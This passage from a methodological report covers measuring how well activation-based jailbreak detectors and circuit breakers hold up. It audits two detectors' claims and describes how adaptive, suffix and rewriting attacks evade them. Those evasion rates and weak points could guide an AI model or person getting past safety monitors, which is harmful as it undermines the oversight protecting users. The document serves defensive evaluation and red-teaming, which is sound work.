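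Precision also falls when a defence works. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 30% of an undefended model's replies are harmful, 95% of the judge's flags are right. If a defence cuts the harmful share to 1%, the judge flags 2.9% of replies, and only 31% of those flags are right. The tester therefore has to estimate precision separately for each defence. Using the undefended model's figure would make a good defence seem to allow almost three times as many harmful replies as it does.

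### What people should check

Reviewers need to read a sample of the replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 100 replies out of 1,000. Reviewers read 50 of the flagged replies and find that 40 are harmful, which suggests 80 among the full 100. They also read 100 of the other 900 and find two harmful ones, which suggests 18 more. The total estimate is 98 harmful replies, compared with 80 if they had checked only the flagged ones. The estimate of 18 is very uncertain, because finding two in 100 is compatible with anything from about two to 63 harmful replies among the 900. It makes sense to read more of the unflagged replies that aren't plain refusals, since the judge is most likely to have missed harmful replies there, as long as the tester weights the results from each group by its size.

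ASR counts behaviours, so an attack succeeds on a behaviour if reviewers confirm at least one of the replies the judge flagged for it. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flags are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged reply is a real success is 50% with one reply and 87.5% with three.

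Reviewers should work from a written definition of success, without knowing which defence produced each reply. Schwinn and colleagues' reviewers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, while StrongREJECT scores replies by how useful they are. Both definitions are reasonable, but they will give different success rates for the same replies. The final judge should also be independent of the attack, because an attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search may exploit that judge's mistakes.

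### Replies that turn into gibberish

Representation rerouting is meant to derail harmful answers, and it often produces text that no judge has been trained to score. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the HarmBench judge's false positive rate was 43% on a model with circuit breakers and 38% on Cygnet, compared with 6% on Llama 3 8B. False positives make a defence look weaker than it is, and they may explain why Limbach and colleagues' estimates fell most for circuit breakers when people checked the replies.

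Judges vary in how they treat incoherent text. In Davis and colleagues' tests, checking only how a reply began counted every incoherent reply as a success, while the simple yes-or-no judges counted none. But those yes-or-no judges also missed more than half of the replies that did answer the request, so they may have rejected the incoherent replies partly because they tend to answer "no".

The opposite error can occur when a reply contains useful information in its first few sentences and then turns into gibberish. A judge that looks at the whole text may dismiss it as incoherent. The tester should save the complete reply and have the judge score the readable part separately. A gibberish detector can flag replies for this separate scoring, but it shouldn't automatically record them as failed attacks.

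Zou and colleagues suggest a cleaner arrangement, in which a probe detects that the circuit breaker has been triggered, stops the reply and shows the user a message. The judge then has to score only what the user received before the reply stopped. The rerouted model with a probe is a different system from the rerouted model alone, so it needs its own test.

Gibberish can also distort measurements of how much a defence harms ordinary users, because a tester who counts only refusals will miss garbled answers to harmless requests. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested circuit-breaker models on OR-Bench's requests, which sound alarming but are harmless. They found incoherent text in 77% of Llama 3's replies and 22.1% of Mistral's. They were promoting a rival defence, and ordinary requests would probably produce less gibberish.

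### Getting past a detector and getting an answer

As with Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the separate rates of evasion and harmful replies don't determine how often both happen in the same attempt. The possible range is widest when both rates are near 50%. For example, if 60 of 100 attempts evade the detector and 50 produce a harmful reply, anywhere from 10 to 50 attempts could do both.

| How the two outcomes overlap | Attempts that do both |
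|---|---|
| As little as possible | 10 |
| As if they were independent | 30 |
| As much as possible | 50 |

At least 10 of the 100 attempts must belong to both groups, because 60 and 50 add up to 110. The maximum is 50 because only 50 attempts produced anything harmful.

The overlap could be larger or smaller than independence would give. In Anthropic's earlier work on text classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), attackers often got past the input filter by replacing dangerous terms with vaguer ones. Many of the answers scored well on the grading rubric but lacked the detail needed to do harm. Evading the filter had made the answers less useful, which reduces the overlap. The multi-turn jailbreaks that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied suggest a larger overlap, because the conversations that drew out harmful answers also moved the activations towards the harmless region.

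The tester should store the detector's verdict and the judge's verdict for every attempt, because combining the results by behaviour too early can count successes that never happened. Suppose the third attempt at a behaviour evades the detector but gets a useless answer, and the seventh gets a harmful answer but is caught. The combined results would show both an evasion and a harmful answer, although no single attempt achieved both. The two verdicts must also concern the same reply, because a model that samples its words at random may answer differently when the tester runs it again.

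### What a small test can show

When every attack in a test fails, the usual way to express how high the true rate could still be is a one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest success rate at which a run of n failures would still happen 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack succeeds on none of 50 behaviours, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%. For 400 behaviours, the bound is 0.75%. Dividing 3 by the number of behaviours gives nearly the same answer. The bound applies only to the attack and budget that the tester used, and it assumes that the behaviours are independent draws from the population of interest. Near-duplicates violate that assumption. Souly and colleagues point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, and these are closer to one test than to 24.

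Testing two defences on 100 behaviours each may not show which is better. Suppose attacks succeed on 5 of 100 behaviours against one defence and on 10 of another 100 against a second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points, so the second defence could be the better one. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, the tester would need about 435 behaviours per defence for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

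A paired comparison makes better use of the same tests. The tester runs the same attack on the same behaviours against both defences and looks only at the behaviours where the results differ. Suppose the second defence failed on the same five behaviours as the first, and on five more. If the defences were equally good, each of those five extra failures would have been equally likely under either defence, and all five would occur under the same one by chance one time in 16. That suggests a real difference but falls short of the usual standard of one in 20. If the two defences had instead failed on entirely different behaviours, the split would be ten to five, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper publishes only the two percentages.

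Chance also affects results through the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The seed can affect how the defence was trained, where the attack's search began and which words the model sampled. The tester should repeat the whole procedure with several seeds and report the result of each run, to show how much the results vary. Nguyen and colleagues ran their benchmark once and claim no statistical significance. They note that 100 replies to each request still make up only one run. Five runs on 100 behaviours are also not equivalent to a test of 500 behaviours, because every run uses the same easy and difficult requests. The tester needs more behaviours to find out whether the result holds for other requests.

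## Reporting standards and how to read a published claim

Readers can compare success rates from two papers only if both report the requests, judge and number of attempts they used. Describing these usually takes a page or two.

### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim and the threat model, including the result that would refute the claim | Otherwise the developers can redefine success after seeing the results |
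| Each attack's access and budget, in replies, queries, computing time and hours of work | A low ASR may mean only that the attacker had little to work with |
| The tuning spent on each attack: how many versions and settings, on how many requests, and by whom | A developer may spend months on a defence and an afternoon attacking it |
| The sources of the training, calibration and test requests, and the method for removing near-duplicates | Test requests from a familiar source make a detector look better than it is |
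| The judge, its exact instructions, and its error rates on replies from this defended model | A judge that is accurate on one model's replies may be poor on another's |
| The decoding settings: temperature, maximum reply length and system prompt | They affect how often the model gives a harmful answer, and whether the judge sees all of it |
| The attempts allowed per behaviour, and how the ASR rises with each one | Readers can then compare tests that stopped at different points |
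| The number of behaviours, a confidence interval, and the result for each seed | Small differences may be due to chance |
| The cost to harmless use: refusals of ordinary and alarming-sounding requests, lost ability, and delay | A defence can reach a low ASR by refusing too much |
| Failed and partial attacks, including any that crashed or produced no prompt | Leaving them out changes the percentage and hides where a search got stuck |
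| The code, weights and replies | Other people can find mistakes that the paper doesn't reveal |

Decoding settings are easy to overlook. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable token, so sending the same request 100 times yields essentially the same reply each time. A defence that looks strong in such a test may do much worse on a service that samples tokens at random. A short limit on reply length can also hide successful attacks. If the tester cuts every reply off after 64 tokens, the judge will miss harmful content that would have started at the hundredth.

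The number of attempts is just as important. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on commercial models, labels its figures for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break in one attempt. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure is 1.4%. Without the label, a reader might compare this figure with an ASR measured over 512 attempts and conclude that the model is far safer than it is.

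An attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether it includes requests for which the attack failed to produce a prompt. Derya and Sunar report that the ASR against an earlier detector, JBShield, rose from a reported 0% to 53.4% in their main test when the attacker knew the defence. The second figure leaves out 12 of the 100 requests, for which the attack produced no prompt, and would be 47% if they were included. Either percentage is defensible if the paper gives both the total number of requests and the number for which the attack produced a prompt.

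The checklist also works on a single sentence in a newspaper. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic's text classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. This includes a baseline, and the sample is large enough that chance is a minor concern. It leaves out who wrote the prompts, whether anyone tuned them against the classifiers, and how many harmless requests the classifiers blocked. A reader would have to look for those details in Anthropic's paper before comparing the 4.4% with any other figure.

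### When publication would help attackers

Some of this material is unsafe to publish. Anyone can copy a working attack on a deployed model, and a harmful reply may be dangerous by itself. The developer can publish the method, budgets and counts, and give the rest to a vetted tester, meaning an outside person or organisation that has agreed to keep it secure. For a latent-space defence, the tester needs:

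- the defended model and an undefended copy with the same settings
- the detector's score for every attempt, or the activations if there is no detector
- every attack prompt and complete reply, including the failures
- the training, calibration and test requests, to look for overlap
- the judge's instructions, its verdicts and any human labels

The tester can send attack code to run on the developer's computers, or use an interface that returns activations and gradients, so the weights don't have to leave those computers. For the most hazardous subjects, the tester can read a sample of replies on the developer's premises. The developer can publish a hash of the test set before testing starts. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody replaced the difficult requests.

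Both sides should settle the terms in advance. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes what tends to happen otherwise. FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave leads, tests models before release for many of the largest developers, yet it still finds that companies dispute how severe a jailbreak is, choose their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act on it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

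An agreement between the tester and the developer could set the severity scale and a deadline for repairs. It should also let the tester publish the overall success rate, whatever it is. If developers can veto bad results, the public record will contain mostly good ones, and readers will have no way to correct for that.

### What existing guidance asks for

The newest guidance covers how serious a jailbreak is rather than how often jailbreaks succeed. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws.

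According to Kumari, the framework has four factors: what the jailbreak unlocks (capability gain), how broad or powerful that is (capability scope), how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice, and how easily others can find and reproduce it. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model. According to SecurityBrief UK, that draft has a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 based on four very similar measures.

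Severity ratings distinguish between jailbreaks that an ASR counts equally. Suppose two defences each let through 5 of 100 cyber requests. If one gave away textbook facts and the other a working method that no public source contains, the equal percentages would be misleading. However, severity ratings cover only jailbreaks that somebody has found, and don't measure how hard people looked. A defence that nobody attacked would therefore have no severe jailbreaks on record.

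An earlier publication, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), is more relevant to latent-space defences. It describes the model-level and system-level safeguards that member companies use or research, along with their known limitations. Its scope is wide enough to include probes and retraining, but it describes current practice and doesn't set a standard for testers to apply.

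FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, specifies attacks that a model should withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents it as a shared minimum built entirely from defences that some developers already run. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes the test method. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 combinations of them against each of four commercial models. Software assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and experts guided the other 500.

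FAR.AI found 448 "universal jailbreaks" for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It put the cost of finding one at roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Expert-guided attacks made up a third of the attempts but produced 385 of Grok's 448 jailbreaks. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200.

The checklist can be applied to the announcement's claim that these two models "did not fail once". An attack counts as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, so the claim would still be true if an attack succeeded on 70% of them. The result is a real achievement against public techniques, but it doesn't mean the ASR was zero. FAR.AI itself says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure.

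Two government bodies have published more general guidance. NIST's taxonomy gives testers common names for attacks and includes warnings about the limits of evaluation. In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, collect evidence that they achieve it, and plan how to reassess the safeguards after release.

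| Guidance | What it asks for or provides | Force | Does it cover internal defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak severity framework, version 1.0 | Scores on four factors for each successful cyber jailbreak | Voluntary; open to comments until 21 December 2026 | Not separately, since it rates the jailbreak whichever safeguard failed |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0 | Resistance to combinations of public attack techniques | Voluntary, with a public ranking | Only as part of the whole product |
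| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Common terms for attacks and remedies | Voluntary | Yes, as targets, for example of fine-tuning that removes them |
| UK AI Security Institute's principles | Stated requirements, evidence and a plan for reassessment | Voluntary | In general terms, as one kind of safeguard |

A developer could follow all four without anyone attacking the latent-space part on its own. That gap will matter more as companies build such defences into products. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing activation classifiers that can interrupt a reply or block an AI agent from using a tool. For now, anyone who wants to know whether a detector works has to read the research paper.

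### Auditing Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar proposed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) after studying what suffix attacks do to the activations of Llama 3 8B. RTV measures how the last five tokens align with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, which gives 15 values. They found that harmless requests mostly had mildly positive values and plain harmful requests had strongly negative ones. Suffix attacks had values near zero at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful pattern by layer 32, a change that neither of the other groups showed.

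RTV turns the 15 numbers into two distances, one to the typical harmless profile and one to the typical harmful profile, and uses the smaller as its score. With a threshold of 4.7, RTV passes a request at distances 3 and 9, which scores 3, and flags one at distances 7 and 8, which scores 7. A plain harmful request also passes, because it is close to the harmful profile. RTV therefore relies on the model to refuse such requests and gives no protection when the model answers one.

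RTV's headline AUROC of 0.99 comes from 164 attack prompts, 100 harmless requests and 100 plain harmful ones. At a 5% false positive rate RTV caught all 164 attacks, and at 1% it caught 133, or 81%. But Derya and Sunar had tuned these attacks against JBShield, so this was a static test of RTV. They also designed the profile after seeing how the same kind of attack behaved, so the test wasn't held out.

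The false positive rate is also less informative than it looks. In one experiment, RTV flagged 7 of 100 harmless requests and 3 of 100 harmful ones, which is exactly the intended 5% overall. This match was guaranteed because Derya and Sunar set the threshold on the same requests they used for the test. None of the harmless requests came from a collection of ones that only sound alarming.

Tests with nine other attacks, using 50 prompts for each, are more useful. RTV caught every prompt from five of them, including translation into Zulu, but it caught only 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR, the automated rewriting attack. So 21 of the 50 PAIR prompts got past RTV, although nobody had adapted them to it. Some of those 21 may not have produced a harmful answer, but a reader who saw only the abstract would not expect RTV to miss so many.

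The abstract's other figure is a 7% ASR under the stronger of two adaptive attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. The attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. Derya and Sunar attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since suppressing refusal makes it harder to resemble a harmless request. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on whether the attacker seriously tried to do both.

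There is reason to doubt that it did. One term in the attack's loss was supposed to reward profiles that resemble those of harmless requests, but minimising the loss as printed does the opposite. The term also had so little weight that closing the typical gap would have changed the loss by only about 0.01, while the rest of the loss could vary by as much as 4. In a pilot on 20 requests, Derya and Sunar tried five weights and chose the smallest because it gave the highest ASR, as one would expect if the term was hindering the attack. Other formulas in the paper have inconsistent signs, so the error may be in the writing and not in the experiment. The code would show which, but Derya and Sunar say they will release it only after peer review.

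The claim that the attack took 13 times as many steps depends on how the steps are counted. The average adaptive attempt took 514.5 search steps, against 39.6 for the earlier attack on JBShield. Most attempts failed after nearly 600 steps, the limit Derya and Sunar set, so the average largely reflects that limit. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, about 4.6 times the earlier attack's average. Counting failures too, the attacker needed about 7,350 steps per success, roughly 90 times as many as in the earlier attack. A company deciding whether RTV would deter attackers would want to know which of these ratios the paper reports.

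### Auditing Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares each request with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. At every layer, it ranks all the prompts by their distance from the request and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If the 40 nearest prompts are harmful and the next ten are harmless, the average is 45.5.

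The averages at successive layers form the request's trajectory. MTK passes this trajectory to an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector that repeatedly splits its data at random and treats an item as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. Zhang and colleagues train the forest only on harmless trajectories, so a jailbreak's drift from harmful neighbours towards harmless ones should stand out.

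MTK's tests against established attacks are broader than RTV's. Zhang and colleagues ran ten attacks on four models and compared MTK with seven other detectors. MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model, and its average AUROC for each model was between 0.92 and 0.95.

The paper's robustness claim for MTK is based on a true positive rate (also called recall) of 0.85 under adaptive attack. It reports that figure for Vicuna 7B in a single setting, and as an average for Llama 2 7B over three attacks, each run with nine settings. In seven of those 27 runs, the attack got harmful answers for at most 5% of requests, and MTK caught all of the attack prompts. Catching an attack that rarely works is weak evidence of robustness, and without those seven runs the average falls to 0.80.

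An attacker wouldn't use an average setting anyway. These are the most informative runs on Llama 2, with all figures in per cent.

| Run | Harmful answers | Caught by MTK | Both harmful and uncaught, as reported | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one chosen for comparison with other detectors | 72 | 76 | 17 | 24 |
| The most harmful answers | 75 | 75 | 19 | 25 |
| The lowest detection rate | 21 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
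| The most room for overlap | 38 | 52 | 18 | 38 |

The reported column again relies on the two rates being independent. In the last run, between 0% and 38% of the attacks could have both drawn a harmful answer and escaped detection. Zhang and colleagues say that successful evasion never exceeded 19%, but their published figures aren't enough to establish that. They also describe the attack in the first row as the strongest of the three, although the one in the second row did better on both measures.

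The sample may have been small too. For two of the three attacks, 17 of the 18 detection rates match a multiple of 1/21 rounded to two decimals, which suggests about 21 prompts in each run. If so, a detection rate of 76% has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 92%.

MTK's ranks have no useful gradient, so all three attacks optimised a substitute for the detector's real score. None of them searched using the real score directly, which is the obvious next step for an attacker who has the code.

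The data splits are weaker than the paper implies. Zhang and colleagues say the reference and test prompts come from different datasets, which would rule out leakage. By their own description, however, the two sets share sources, though the individual prompts may all be different. AdvBench supplied about a third of the harmful references and all of the requests behind the jailbreaks. OR-Bench supplied a quarter of the harmless references and the alarming-sounding requests on which MTK had a false positive rate of only 2%.

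The choice of references affects the results. When Zhang and colleagues took the harmless references from one dataset and the harmful ones from another, the AUROC ranged from 0.818 to 0.929 depending on the pair of datasets. Independent tests by Tehabsim and colleagues showed that MTK's false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold.

The two papers compare as follows.

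| | RTV | MTK |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, plus two that accept images; adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna only |
| Attack classes tested | Optimised suffixes, automated rewriting, fixed templates, translation and encoding | Optimised suffixes, automated rewriting, fixed templates, persuasion in a single message, translation, and images |
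| Attack classes missing | Multi-turn persuasion, prefilled answers, changes to embeddings, human experts | Multi-turn persuasion, prefilled answers, changes to embeddings, human experts |
| Adaptive attacks | Two, by the developers | Three, by the developers |
| Code | Promised after peer review | Public |
| Independent tests | None reported | False positives and choice of references; no adaptive attack |

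Derya and Sunar acknowledge most of RTV's gaps, including the single model and the weak result on PAIR. They leave attacks on embeddings to future work, which is an important omission because Bailey and colleagues had already used such attacks to defeat other detectors based on Mahalanobis distance.

### A scale of evidence

A reader can place any published defence on the following scale by looking for the strongest kind of test that it has been through.

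| Level | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A comparison, such as a circuit breaker or an immune system | The idea may be worth testing |
| 1 | A pattern in the activations | The defence has a signal to work with, at least on similar text |
| 2 | Established attacks on held-out requests, with simple baselines and a measured cost to harmless use | The defence stops people who use those attacks and don't know about it |
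| 3 | Adaptive attacks by the developers | The developers failed to break it in the way they tried |
| 4 | Adaptive attacks by the developers that pass the diagnostic checks, with code and replies that outsiders can examine | The developers made a competent attempt to break it |
| 5 | Adaptive attacks by independent testers who know the design and can see the detector's scores or the activations | How well the defence withstands people who want to break it, up to the stated budget |

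The level describes how much people know about a defence, not how good it is. Circuit breakers, for example, have been through independent adaptive attacks, which succeeded. A defence at level 2 with an ASR of 1% could be better or far worse than one at level 5 with an ASR of 20%, but only the second figure gives a useful estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

A high level also doesn't make up for gaps at lower levels. Testing with an adaptive suffix attack doesn't show whether the defence works in multi-turn conversations, and a paper that reports such a test may still have measured false positives on the wrong requests. Any statement of the level should therefore include the attack classes and models to which it applies.

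MTK meets level 3 for optimised suffixes on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Its public code brings it close to level 4, but Zhang and colleagues would also have to count the attacks that both succeed and escape detection, and try a search guided by the real score. For the other attack classes they tested, MTK has only static results, with test requests from partly familiar sources, so it doesn't fully meet level 2.

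RTV is provisionally at level 3 for optimised suffixes on Llama 3 8B. If the code contains the same sign error as the paper, the adaptive test won't count. The remaining static results fall short of level 2, because the false positive test included no alarming-sounding requests and used a threshold set on the test data. If the code is correct, RTV will stay at level 3, but the 58% detection rate on PAIR will still be the first thing for an independent tester to investigate.
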